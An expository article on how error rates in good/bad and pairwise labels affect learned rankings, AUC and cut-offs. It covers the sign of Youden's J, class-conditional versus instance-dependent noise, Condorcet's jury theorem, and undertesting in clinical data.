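# Learning preferences from noisy good and bad labels, and when label errors invert the ranking

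## Labels, errors and learned rankings

Many computer systems learn what is good from labels that people attach to examples. A search engine orders pages by relevance, a diagnostic program orders scans by how suspicious they look, and a company training a chatbot orders possible answers by how well people like them. In each case, people label options as "good" or "bad", or say which of two is better, and a program uses these judgements to score and rank every option. There are always some wrong labels, because people press the wrong button, misread an instruction, or click on a search result and regret it. These errors often average out with enough labels, but under some conditions no amount of data corrects them, and the learner ranks the worse option higher. The outcome depends mostly on how frequent the errors are and whether they are equally common for every option.

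### From a judgement to a score

The *true good rate*, q, of an option, such as one answer from a chatbot, is the probability that an error-free judge would label it good. The true ranking orders options by q. The example used throughout has two options, A with q = 0.8 and B with q = 0.6. If error-free judges label each option 1,000 times, A will get about 800 good labels and B about 600. A is better, but B is also decent, and A's roughly 200 bad labels are not errors.

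Between the judgement and the record something can go wrong, in either direction. The *missed-good rate*, α, is the probability that a label that should be "good" enters the record as "bad" (a false negative). The *false-good rate*, β, is the probability that a label that should be "bad" enters it as "good" (a false positive). The learner has access only to the record. What it can find out about an option, given endless labels, is the *observed good rate*, g: the share of recorded labels that read "good". A "good" in the record has two possible origins, a good judgement that came through intact and a bad one that flipped, so

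g = (1 − α)q + β(1 − q).

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general form of this relation in which error rates may vary between options. For option A, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the two terms are 0.72 and 0.04, so g is 0.76.

The two error rates combine into the *signal strength* J = 1 − α − β, known in medical testing as Youden's index. Weisstein's *Youden's J Statistic* defines it as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Sensitivity is the chance of a positive result when the condition is present (here 1 − α), and specificity is the chance of a negative result when it is absent (here 1 − β). J runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the labels are perfect. At 0 they are worthless, because a bad case is as likely to be labelled "good" as a good one. Below 0 they mislead, and if the error rates are the same for every option,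 the ranking is inverted exactly when J is negative.

The simplest learner is a counting learner, which scores each option by its share of "good" labels and sorts the options by score. As labels accumulate, this share settles at g, so the learner ends up ranking by g, whatever q was. This makes it a convenient test case, because any lasting error in its ranking must come from the labels.

Counting, however, needs many labels for the same option, and an answer to one person's question may get a single label or none. Practical systems therefore usually train a model on features of the options, such as the words of an answer or the text of a page. The model is a *scorer*, a function that assigns a number to any option, including options that nobody has labelled. Labels on one option now also affect the scores of others. Suppose that length is the only feature, that A is short and B is long,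 and that long answers generally get better labels in the rest of the data. The model will then tend to rank B above A even if A's own labels are better than B's, and this can happen without any label errors. Menon and his co-authors avoid this problem in their theory by assuming a class of functions rich enough to fit the true pattern. That assumption is reasonable for isolating the effect of label errors, but a real model may not satisfy it.

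### Close calls are not errors

An option may collect both "good" and "bad" labels because it is a close call on which even perfect judges would split, or because the judges agree but some labels are recorded wrongly. Menon and colleagues use "noise" only for the second case, an "additional, exogenous uncertainty in the labelling process" beyond any uncertainty in the clean labels. Label error has the same narrow meaning here. The distinction matters because both cases can produce the same data. An option with q = 0.5 and no recording errors has g = 0.5, as does an option with q = 1 whose "good" labels are recorded as "bad" half the time. A counting learner cannot tell these options apart, even though the second is better.

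In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labelling the way survey statisticians treat an interview, as a measurement whose result is a true value plus an error. They split the error by its source. Some comes from the item, as with "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which doesn't make clear whether the bird or the cage can talk. Some comes from the annotator, as when a person without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false, and does so again on a second try. The rest comes from passing circumstances, as when a tired annotator gets a claim about Venus right once and wrong the next time.

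In the basic version of their model, every item has one true label, so any other label counts as an error even when the item is ambiguous. Their second version allows the true label to differ between annotators. Ambiguity can affect either q or the error rates α and β. If careful judges would divide over an option, its q is near one half. If they would agree on reflection but the option is easy to misread, its error rates are high. Disagreement between annotators is therefore a poor estimate of label error. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that much disagreement is legitimate and should stay in the data, and they distinguish it from plain errors such as misclicks and misread instructions. They cite an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers, in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and fewer than a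 quarter of those cases were attributable to pure error.

Separating label errors from plausible variation takes extra work from the annotators. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a dataset built to do this for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explain their labels, and a validation round, which includes their own labels, then exposes some of them as errors. The paper also acknowledges that the field has no agreed theory of what distinguishes an error from a plausible variant. This doesn't affect the mathematics, since q can stand for whatever an error-free judge drawn from the relevant population would say, but it is a real obstacle to estimating α or β.

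### Single labels and comparison labels

The labels so far each rate a single option, as a thumbs-up does for a chatbot's answer. A *comparison label* records which of two options is better, as when a chatbot shows two answers side by side and asks the user to pick one. OpenAI has described using both kinds for ChatGPT. It used side-by-side preferences and thumbs ratings to help judge candidate models in small trials, and for an April 2025 update it also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in training as an additional reward signal.

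A thumbs-up doesn't require a second answer to the same question, an advantage that *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) stresses. With comparisons, the judge doesn't have to decide how good is good enough, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that they are often easier and more reliable than scores. Developers who collect comparisons typically use them to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs to guide another model's training. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines the probability that one option is preferred to the other. The resulting scores rank outputs but don't measure absolute quality.

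A ranking can also be learned from comparisons without scoring each item. In *Robust Reductions from Ranking to Classification*, Balcan, Bansal and colleagues train a classifier to predict which of two items should rank higher, apply it to every pair, and sort the items by their number of wins. The classifier's predictions can form a cycle, with X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. No set of scores can produce such a cycle, and the sorting step has to break it.

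### Measuring a ranking

The *base rate* is the share of items in a collection that are truly good. The effect of a given pair of error rates on the recorded labels depends on it. Suppose the error rates α and β are both 0.1. With a base rate of 0.7, about one recorded "good" in 22 is false. With a base rate of 0.1, half of them are, because the many bad items produce as many false "good" labels as the few good items produce true ones. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) uses α and β for contamination shares, such as the share of recorded "good" labels that are false, and ρ for the error rates, so its formulas need translating before they are compared with those here.

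The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking as the probability that a randomly drawn good item scores higher than a randomly drawn bad one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means that every good item ranks above every bad one, 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means that the ranking is completely inverted. Because the definition draws one item from each group, the AUC does not depend on the base rate.

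Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, work through an example from radiology. A single reader rated CT images of 109 patients, 58 of them normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". There are 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal image. A pair scores 1 if the abnormal image had the higher rating and one half if the ratings tied. The average score is 0.893, which is the AUC. Although the reader rated each image separately, the calculation uses those ratings to simulate what the reader would have chosen if each pair had been shown side by side.

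A correct ranking can have an AUC below 1. Suppose A and B each come up on 100 occasions, and error-free judges find A good on 80 of them and B good on 60, giving 140 good cases and 60 bad ones. Scoring A above B puts the good case ahead in 3,200 of the 8,400 mixed pairs, behind in 1,200, and level in 4,000. Counting ties as half, the AUC is about 0.62. It falls short of 1 because A and B are each good on some occasions and bad on others. This is still the highest AUC any scoring of A and B can reach, since, as Menon and colleagues note, any scorer that keeps the order of the true good rates maximises the AUC. The inverted ranking, B above A, has an AUC of about 0.38. Balcan and colleagues handle the same problem by measuring *regret*, the loss beyond the lowest achievable loss, which excludes loss from uncertainty that no learner could remove.

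### Inversions, chance reversals and misplaced cut-offs

A counting learner can rank B above A even when every label is correct, if it has too few labels. With one error-free label per option, it ranks B higher when A's label is "bad" and B's is "good", which has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The probabilities for larger numbers of labels follow from the binomial distribution.

| Error-free labels per option | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
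|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| 5 | 64% | 21% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A wrong order of this kind is a *chance reversal*, and more labels correct it. The small rise from one label to five occurs only because there are fewer ties. The same sampling error affects any measurement of a ranking's quality. Hanley and McNeil estimated a standard error of about 0.03 for the 0.893 they obtained from 109 images.

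An *inversion* is a wrong order that more labels do not correct, unlike a chance reversal. The simplest way to produce one is to swap the two buttons, so that every "good" is recorded as "bad" and every "bad" as "good". Then α = β = 1, J = −1, and the observed good rates are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The table's columns for A and B change places. With five labels each, the learner puts B ahead 64% of the time, and with a hundred it almost always does. A learner that judges its reliability by the amount of data it has will therefore be most confident when it is most likely to be wrong.

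Label errors can also make a cut-off wrong while leaving the ranking correct. Many systems have to decide which options are good enough as well as which are better, so they need a threshold on the score. Suppose that 40% of "good" labels are recorded as "bad" and no "bad" labels are recorded as "good", so that α = 0.4 and β = 0. The observed good rates fall from 0.8 to 0.48 for A and from 0.6 to 0.36 for B. The order is unchanged, but a learner that accepts only options with more than half "good" labels will now reject both, even though their true rates are above one half. For constant error rates with positive J, Menon et al. (2015) give the threshold on g that corresponds to one half on q. In the notation used here it is (1 − α + β)/2, which is 0.3 in this case, and both options exceed it.

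Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, recommends that search engines, whose labels come from clicks and fallible reviewers, learn the ranking from the plentiful noisy data and set the cut-off with a small set of clean labels. This advice is sound as long as the noisy data preserve the order. When error rates are constant, an inverted order always comes with a faulty division into good and bad, so the clean labels would probably reveal the error. When error rates differ between options, a learner can get the order wrong even if the cut-off is right.

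## The same error rates for every option

Suppose that the missed-good rate α and the false-good rate β are the same for every option. The chance of a wrong label then depends only on whether a case is truly good or bad, not on whether it comes from A or B. This is known in the literature as class-conditional noise. It is a strong assumption, and real labels often violate it. When it holds, the sign of J alone determines which order the learner arrives at, given enough labels.

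### What constant errors do to the order

The observed good rate is g = (1 − α)q + β(1 − q). Multiplying out the second term gives (1 − α)q + β − βq, and collecting the terms in q gives

g = β + (1 − α − β)q = β + Jq.

This is a straight line. An option that error-free judges would never call good (q = 0) still collects "good" labels at the rate β. An option that they would always call good (q = 1) collects them at the rate 1 − α. Every other option lies on the line between these two points, and the slope of the line is J. Subtracting B's observed rate from A's removes β:

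g(A) − g(B) = J × (q(A) − q(B)).

Menon and colleagues (2016) give this equation as the simplest case of a more general one, and remark that it immediately implies that order is preserved. If J is positive, every gap between two options shrinks by the same factor and keeps its sign. If J is zero, every gap is zero and the record contains no information about the order. If J is negative, every gap changes sign. For the running pair, with q = 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, the observed rates are as follows.

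| α and β (both) | J | g for A | g for B | Order after endless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A above B |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.54 | A above B |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.44 | 0.48 | B above A |

Constant error rates multiply every gap between options by the same factor, J, so they can't reorder only part of a list. With unlimited labels, a learner that counts them recovers the true order if J is positive, no order if J is zero, and the reverse order if J is negative. If such a learner picks the top option out of a hundred, it will pick the best one when J is slightly above zero and the worst one when J is slightly below.

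The condition J > 0 is the same as 1 − α > β, which means that a truly good case must be more likely to receive a "good" label than a truly bad case is. Neither error rate has to be small. Consider an app that offers only a thumbs-up button, whose developer treats every answer without a thumbs-up as "bad". Few people praise an answer they dislike, so β is close to zero, but most satisfied users press nothing, so α is very high. Researchers call such data positive-unlabelled, and Menon and colleagues treat one version of it as the special case β = 0. J is then 1 − α, which cannot be negative. If 99% of satisfied users press nothing, the observed rates are 0.008 for A and 0.006 for B, so A still ranks above B. This assumes that satisfied users are equally likely to press nothing for either option.

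The rates α and β are averages over everyone who labels. If items are assigned to labellers at random, the pool's J is the average of the labellers' individual values, weighted by how many labels each supplies. Suppose most labellers err 10% of the time in both directions, so their J is 0.8. The rest judge every item correctly but have their two buttons swapped, so their J is −1. The pool's J reaches zero when the people with swapped buttons supply about 44% of the labels. Below that share, their labels shrink the measured gaps between options but don't invert the ranking.

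Labels with a negative J can still be informative. Labels with α = β = 0.6 carry as much information as labels with α = β = 0.4, and a learner given the sign of J could reverse its ranking and be right. Theorists often handle the negative case with this kind of reversal. Menon and colleagues restrict their 2015 analysis to cases equivalent to a positive J and note that otherwise one can swap the two groups of labelled items. Their 2016 paper assumes α + β < 1 for every option, so that there is always some signal to learn from. This is harmless mathematically, but in practice someone must already know that J is negative to make the swap. A learner that wrongly assumes a positive J will accept the inverted ranking.

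### Most labels can be wrong

The sign condition differs from requiring that most labels be right. If π is the base rate, the share of wrong labels is πα + (1 − π)β, which weights each error rate by the share of items it applies to, whereas J depends on the plain sum α + β. The two conditions agree if α = β or if half the items are good, because in both cases a majority of wrong labels means that α + β exceeds one. In other collections, most labels can be right even though α + β exceeds one, or wrong even though it is below one.

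If 900 of 1,000 items are truly good (π = 0.9), with α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, then on average 630 good items are labeled "bad" and 10 bad items are labeled "good", so 64% of the labels are wrong. But a good item is still more likely than a bad one to be labeled "good" (30% versus 10%). J is therefore 0.2, and A still ranks above B, with observed rates of 0.26 and 0.22.

Suppose only 100 of 1,000 items are good (π = 0.1), with α = 0.95 and β = 0.1. Errors affect 95 of the good items and 90 of the bad ones, so 81.5% of the labels are right. But a good item has a 5% chance of a "good" label, against 10% for a bad item, so J is −0.05 and B (0.07) ranks above A (0.06).

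A labeller who marks everything "bad" without looking is right 90% of the time in a collection where 90% of the items are bad, and J is zero. The second case is less surprising by comparison, because its accuracy of 81.5% is lower. The overall share of correct labels therefore cannot show whether a ranking will be preserved. A quality check has to count the errors on truly good items separately from those on truly bad ones.

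### The same condition for AUC

When each item has a single noisy label, a learner can compute each candidate scorer's AUC on those labels and keep the scorer with the highest AUC. Whether this works depends on how the noisy AUC relates to the clean AUC, which is the AUC the same scorer would have on error-free labels.

*Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves the relation by sorting pairs of items into kinds. Items labeled "good" form one pile, and items labeled "bad" form another. The share of truly good items is a in the "good" pile and b in the "bad" pile. Each pair contains one item drawn from each pile.

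- With probability a(1 − b), both labels are right. The scorer puts the item from the "good" pile ahead with a probability equal to the clean AUC.
- With probability (1 − a)b, both labels are wrong, and that probability is one minus the clean AUC.
- Otherwise the two items are both truly good or both truly bad. Taken over all such pairs, the scorer puts the item from the "good" pile ahead half the time.

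Adding these up gives

noisy AUC − ½ = (a − b) × (clean AUC − ½).

The difference a − b still has to be expressed in the two error rates. Let π̄ be the share of "good" labels in the whole record, which by the straight-line formula is β + Jπ. The "good" pile then has a truly good share of a = π(1 − α)/π̄, and the "bad" pile has b = πα/(1 − π̄). Substituting these and simplifying gives

noisy AUC − ½ = J × π(1 − π)/(π̄(1 − π̄)) × (clean AUC − ½).

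The fraction in the middle is positive whenever the collection has both good and bad items and the record has both kinds of label. The sign therefore depends only on J, as it does for the counting learner. Menon and colleagues proved the relation in 2015, in terms of contamination shares, and described the AUC as immune to label corruption. The errors do change the value of the AUC, usually by a lot, but while J is positive they do not change which of two scorers has the higher value. Xie and colleagues assume that the first pile contains the larger share of good items. They call this no loss of generality, which is true in the algebra, where the names of the piles can be swapped, but for a learner with real labels it amounts to assuming that J is positive.

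If a team compares any two finished models, even poor ones, on a noisy test set, the model with the higher noisy AUC also has the higher clean AUC, given enough test items, constant error rates and a positive J. The team does not need to know α or β. A training procedure that maximises something other than the AUC may not have this immunity to label noise.

The correct ranking of A and B, which had a clean AUC of 0.62 in the earlier example, has a noisy AUC of 0.54 at α = β = 0.3. At α = β = 0.6, its noisy AUC is 0.48, while that of the inverted ranking is 0.52. A learner that maximises noisy AUC will therefore choose the inverted ranking, and the inversion can't be detected from the score alone because 0.52 is above chance.

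The size of the effect depends on the base rate. With α = β = 0.1 and as many good items as bad ones, a perfect ranking has a noisy AUC of 0.9. If only one item in a hundred is good, the same ranking and error rates give 0.54, because only about one in twelve items labeled good is actually good. A low AUC on noisy labels for a rare property is therefore weak evidence against a scorer.

To test the theory, Menon and colleagues randomly flipped training labels in a range of standard datasets, trained a small neural network on each corrupted set and measured its AUC on clean test labels, averaging over 100 random corruptions. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, the AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.951 on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, and from 0.991 to 0.988 on about 14,000 images of handwritten threes and eights. J is 0.4 at these error rates, so the flips had removed 60% of each gap between observed rates.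 The losses were greater in smaller datasets and at higher error rates, as expected if the remaining damage is ordinary sampling error. No flip rate exceeded 0.49, so J was never negative and the experiment supports only the claim that order is preserved, since it didn't test for inversion.

### Why the cut-off moves when the order does not

The order of the options depends only on the slope of the line, but a cut-off also depends on β. When J is positive, a developer who wants to accept every option with a true good rate above t can use a cut-off of β + Jt on the observed rate.

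False "good" labels can push poor options above one half, just as missed "good" labels pushed two decent options below it in the previous section. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the observed rates are 0.82 for A, 0.74 for B, and 0.58 for a poor third option, C, with q = 0.2. The order A, B, C is right, but a learner that accepts anything above one half accepts all three. It would accept nearly any option, since even a worthless one receives "good" labels half the time. The correct cut-off here is 0.7. If α and β are equal, an option with q = ½ has an observed rate of one half, so a cut-off of one half remains correct as long as J is positive. Equal rates are a special case, however, and the two can be far apart, as they are for the thumbs-up button.

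Choosing a cut-off by its accuracy on the noisy labels doesn't help. In the earlier case, with α = 0.4 and β = 0, rejecting both A and B agrees with 58% of the noisy labels and accepting both agrees with 42%. Accepting both would agree with 70% of clean labels.

A learner can place one cut-off, at the average observed rate, without knowing the error rates. Because π̄ = β + Jπ, an option whose true rate is above the average of the collection also has an observed rate above the average of the record. Menon and colleagues show that cutting at the average minimises the *balanced error*, the mean of the share of bad items accepted and the share of good items rejected. They also prove that, in general, a learner cannot find any other cut-off from the noisy data without knowing something about the error rates or the base rate. A learner can thus separate the better-than-average options from the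 rest, but most applications need more than that. In their experiments, noise affected even this cut-off more than it affected the ranking. On the Segment dataset of 2,310 examples, the balanced error rose from zero to 3.2% at α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, while the AUC stayed at 0.9997.

### How many labels the errors cost

Label errors also make chance reversals more likely. Suppose that a counting learner has n labels for each option. The difference between the two observed shares has an average of J × (q(A) − q(B)) and a standard deviation of √(V/n), where

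V = g(A)(1 − g(A)) + g(B)(1 − g(B)).

V can never exceed one half, and for the running pair it is already 0.40 without any errors. Label errors therefore shrink the average difference while leaving the random variation about the same. To restore the ratio between the two, n has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/J². By the usual normal approximation, the number of labels per option that gives the right order 99% of the time is

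n = 5.4 × V / (J² × (q(A) − q(B))²).

For A and B, the learner needs about 54 labels each without errors and 410 at α = β = 0.3. It needs 1,700 at 0.4, about 6,750 at 0.45, and about 170,000 at 0.49. Halving J multiplies the number by four. Halving the gap in true quality has the same effect, so the two increases multiply when the options are close and the labels are noisy.

With 100 labels each and no errors, the learner ranks A and B in the wrong order about once in a thousand trials. At α = β = 0.3, this happens about one time in eight. Both figures count a tie as half a reversal, as if the learner tossed a coin. The observed rates of 0.62 and 0.54 are still in the correct order, but 100 labels per option are not enough to distinguish them reliably.

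The 1/J² rule assumes that the observed rates stay well away from zero and one. The thumbs-up button is an exception. With β = 0 and α = 0.99, J is only 0.01, yet about 19,000 impressions per option are enough for 99% reliability. With the same J and equal error rates, the learner would need nearly 680,000. A rare signal with no false positives has little random variation, so the number of impressions needed grows roughly as 1/J.

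Menon and colleagues reach a related conclusion for trained scorers. A scorer's shortfall in clean AUC, compared with the best possible scorer, equals its shortfall in noisy AUC divided by the slope of noisy AUC against clean AUC. For the running pair at α = β = 0.3, that slope is about 0.34, so a scorer that falls 0.01 short on the noisy labels falls about 0.03 short on clean ones. For the number of samples needed under different kinds of corruption, they refer to van Rooyen and Williamson, who argue that buyers of data sets need a way to compare the usefulness of different types of data. The calculation for A and B gives a simple version of such a comparison. At α = β = 0.3, a clean label is as useful as about seven and a half noisy ones, so clean labels are the better purchase if they cost less than about seven and a half times as much.

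### Condorcet's jury theorem

Collecting more labels helps only if J is positive. If J is negative, more labels make the learner more likely to get the order wrong. The table gives the probability that the counting learner ranks A above B, again with ties settled by a coin flip.

| Labels per option | No errors (J = 1) | α = β = 0.3 (J = 0.4) | α = β = 0.5 (J = 0) | α = β = 0.6 (J = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
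| 1 | 60% | 54% | 50% | 48% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 87.4% | 50% | 28.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% | under 0.1% |

In the last column, a learner with one label per option finds the right order nearly as often as a coin flip would. With 100 labels per option, it still finds the right order about 28% of the time, by luck, and with 10,000 it almost never does. Smaller samples do better here only because their results are more random.

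The same pattern appears in a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a jury decides a yes-or-no question by majority, and each juror is independently right with probability p. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half. A jury of 101 is right about 98% of the time with p = 0.6, and about 2% with p = 0.4.

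The counting learner can be treated as such a jury if each label for A is paired at random with one for B. A pair whose labels differ counts as a vote for the option labelled "good", and a pair whose labels agree counts as an abstention. A's lead in votes equals its lead in "good" labels, so a majority vote gives the same result as the counting learner. A vote is right with probability 0.73 when there are no errors, 0.58 at α = β = 0.3 and 0.46 at α = β = 0.6. This probability crosses one half where J crosses zero.

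A jury must meet a stricter condition to judge one option on its own than to compare two. If an option is certainly good (q = 1) and α = 0.7, then 70% of its labels will be "bad", and a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong majority verdict. To judge single options correctly by majority, both error rates must be below one half. Ranking only requires their sum to be below one, because comparing two options cancels any bias the labellers have towards saying "bad".

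Condorcet's result and the sample-size calculation both assume that label errors are independent given an option's true quality, so knowing that one label is wrong doesn't help predict whether the next one is. This assumption fails easily. In the example from Chew and colleagues, the annotator who twice marked a true claim about vitamin D as false gave two labels based on one opinion. Suppose that any two labels for the same option have a correlation of 0.1. A hundred labels are then about as informative as nine independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be no more informative than ten. With this correlation and α = β = 0.3, the learner will rank B above A roughly 36% of the time even with a million labels for each option.

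More labels from the same source can correct a ranking that was reversed by chance, but not one that was reversed because the label errors agree. The remedy depends on why they agree. If one careless annotator supplied all of option A's labels, labels from other people will dilute the mistake. If something about A misleads people, such as a correct answer in clumsy prose, new annotators will tend to make the same mistake, and A then has different error rates from the other options.

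## Error rates that differ between options

When people misjudge some options more often than others, a single α and β no longer apply to the whole list. Each option has its own missed-good rate and false-good rate, and therefore its own J. Researchers call this instance-dependent noise. A positive J is enough to preserve the ranking when error rates are constant, but when they differ between options, the ranking can be inverted even if J is positive for every option.

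### The swap condition

Let the better option have a true good rate q and error rates α and β, and let the worse option have q′, α′ and β′. The two observed good rates are β + Jq and β′ + J′q′. With endless labels, a counting learner therefore ranks the worse option first when

β + Jq < β′ + J′q′.

Suppose labellers are hard on A and lenient with B. They label 40% of A's good cases bad and 10% of its bad cases good (α = 0.4, β = 0.1). For B, they label 10% of the good cases bad and 30% of the bad cases good (α′ = 0.1, β′ = 0.3). If the true rates are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, A's observed rate is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50 and B's is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.66. B therefore ranks above A, even though no error rate exceeds 0.4 and 74% of the labels are right when both options have equally many. With 100 labels per option, a learner ranks B first about 99% of the time.

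Subtracting one observed rate from the other and regrouping the terms gives

g(A) − g(B) = J(q − q′) − (α − α′)q′ + (β − β′)(1 − q′).

Menon and colleagues use a similar difference formula in their 2016 proofs about order. The term J(q − q′) is the gap that would remain if B had A's error rates, and here it favours A by 0.10. A's extra missed-good labels subtract 0.18, and its fewer false "good" labels subtract another 0.08, so A ends up 0.16 behind B.

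Only the first term shrinks as the two options get closer in quality, so a small difference in error rates can swap close options. If β is 0.1 for both options and α′ is 0.1, A falls behind B once A's missed-good rate passes 0.3. If B's true rate were 0.78 instead of 0.6, A would fall behind at 0.12. Swapping two close options loses little, because they are nearly equally good. A large loss requires a large difference in error rates, as in the example with 0.50 and 0.66.

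When error rates differ between options, the sign of J no longer determines whether label errors invert the ranking. For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 for A, and both rates are 0.6 for B, J is negative for both options, but A, the better option, still has the higher observed rate (0.52 against 0.48).

Average error rates don't reveal the inversion either. Pooled across the first example, labellers marked 27% of the good cases as bad and 23% of the bad cases as good. This gives a J of about 0.5, which would be high enough to preserve the ranking if the error rates were the same for every option. Testing on labels with the same errors wouldn't reveal the problem. On these labels, the correct ranking has an AUC of 0.42 and the inverted ranking has 0.58, so a team that chooses the model with the higher AUC will choose the inverted one.

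With a thumbs-up button, a small difference in error rates can reverse the ranking. A stayed ahead when 99% of satisfied users pressed nothing for either option. If the figure is 99% for A but 98% for B, B's observed rate is 0.012 against A's 0.008, and B ranks first. When β is zero for both options, the swap condition reduces to (1 − α)q < (1 − α′)q′. Here, B overtakes A if B's satisfied users are over one-third more likely to press the button than A's.

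### Untested patients

Hospital records contain a version of the same problem. Developers who train a model to rank patients by risk often use test results as labels and treat untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses the term *disparate censorship* to mean that clinicians test one group of patients at a different rate from another. The paper cites examples from earlier research, such as lower rates of colon cancer screening for Black patients and biases in the cardiac evaluation of women.

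A positive test result is the "good" label here. If the tests are accurate, β is zero and α is the share of patients who would test positive but whom nobody tests, out of all who would test positive. A patient with a 30% risk from a group that clinicians test half the time has an observed rate of 0.15. A patient with a 20% risk from a group they test 90% of the time has an observed rate of 0.18, so the model learns to rank the second patient higher.

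Unequal testing can be harmless. Clinicians have good reason to test high-risk patients more, and if testing depends only on risk and rises with it, the rate of observed positives, which is the testing rate times the risk, ranks patients in the same order as risk does. Chang and colleagues therefore distinguish disparate censorship from *undertesting*, which means a lower testing rate at the same level of risk. They measure ranking quality with the ordinary AUC within each group and with a cross-group AUC, the probability that a sick patient from one group scores above a healthy patient from the other. The distinction matters because testing rates that are uniform within each group but differ between groups preserve the order within each group but can misrank patients from different groups.

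Their analysis, supported by simulations, also identifies cases where undertesting creates no gap in ranking performance between the groups. If two groups have the same features and the same relation between features and disease, a model cannot distinguish them and performs equally well on both. If the groups differ only in how common each feature is, undertesting the lower-risk group also creates no gap, although the proof assumes that the features perfectly separate sick from healthy patients. That guarantee does not hold when the undertested group has higher risk.

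### Errors that grow with quality

The examples so far involve labellers or clinicians who treat two options differently for reasons unrelated to quality. Inversion can also arise when error rates follow quality by a smooth rule and the two kinds of error are equally common for each option. Menon and colleagues construct such a case in an appendix. Every label flips with probability q/2, whichever way it originally pointed, so α = β = q/2. The flip probability is below one half for every option short of perfection. Substituting it into the formula for the observed rate gives

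g = q/2 + (1 − q)q = q(3/2 − q).

The last line of the paper's derivation prints this as z(2 − z), with z in place of q. That must be a slip, because z(2 − z) increases as z goes from 0 to 1 and would preserve the order.

| True good rate q | Flip probability | Observed good rate g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.52 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.52 |

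The observed rate rises until the true rate q reaches 0.75 and then falls, so an option at 0.95 ranks below one at 0.75 and level with one at 0.55. The gap between the observed rates of two options is (q − q′)(3/2 − q − q′), so a pair swaps exactly when its true rates add up to more than 1.5. A and B add up to 1.4, so they narrowly keep their order. The learner correctly orders options below 0.75 among themselves and reverses the order of those above it. Constant error rates cannot produce a partial reversal like this. Reversals at the top do the most harm when the learner has to pick a single winner.

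Menon and his co-authors offer this artificial rule as a counterexample, not as a description of real labellers. Something similar could happen where the best work is the hardest to recognise, as when non-specialists judge specialist answers.

Sorting the options into good and bad still works under this rule. Write f for an option's flip probability. When α = β = f, the formula for g can be rearranged to

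g − ½ = (1 − 2f)(q − ½).

While f is below one half, label errors move each option closer to one half but never past it. The option at 0.95 starts 0.45 above one half and keeps a twentieth of that distance, about 0.02. The option at 0.75 starts 0.25 above and keeps a quarter, about 0.06. Both are still classified as good, because classification only compares each option with one half. But their ranking has reversed, because the better option's distance shrank so much more that it is now the closer of the two to one half. Menon and colleagues conclude that a learner that classifies optimally on the noisy labels also does so on clean ones, provided that each option's two error rates are equal and below one half.

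This guarantee covers only a cut-off at one half. To accept options with a true rate above some other value t, a learner would need a cut-off of t + f(1 − 2t) on the observed rate, so the right cut-off depends on f. For t = 0.8, it is 0.515 for the option with a true rate of 0.95 and 0.575 for the option with a true rate of 0.75. No single cut-off can accept the first and reject the second, because the first has the lower observed rate. Constant error rates, by contrast, moved the cut-off but kept the options in order.

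### When the order survives

Menon and colleagues also prove that some patterns of varying error do not change the order. They assume that α + β is below one for every option and that three other conditions hold.

- Both error rates depend on an option only through a score that orders the options as their true good rates do. This excludes errors that follow something other than quality, as when raters fall for flattery or polished style, or when clinicians test one group of patients less than another.
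- Both rates peak at the close calls. They may rise or stay level as q climbs towards one half, and beyond one half they may only fall or stay level. This excludes labellers who err more often on excellent options than on decent ones, and so rules out the q/2 example. It equally excludes labellers who err more often on terrible options than on mediocre ones.
- The difference α − β does not grow with quality. This excludes labellers who become stricter as options improve, in the sense that false "good" labels dry up faster than missed ones do.

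The order can fail without the last requirement. Suppose that labellers miss 30% of the good cases for both options, and pass half of B's bad cases but none of A's. These rates are consistent with errors that peak at the close calls, J is positive for both options, and A's labels are strictly more accurate than B's. Yet A, the better option, ranks lower, with an observed rate of 0.56 against B's 0.62, because B receives false "good" labels and A does not.

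The difference formula explains why the three requirements together are enough. If two options are both above one half, the better one has no more errors of either kind. A lower missed-good rate increases its lead, and a lower false-good rate reduces it. By the last requirement, the drop in the missed-good rate from the worse option to the better one is at least as large as the drop in the false-good rate. The missed-good difference also has more weight, because it is multiplied by q′, which is above one half, while the false-good difference is multiplied by 1 − q′. The net effect of the varying errors therefore cannot be negative, and the better option keeps at least the lead that J(q − q′) gives it. The argument for two options below one half is symmetric.

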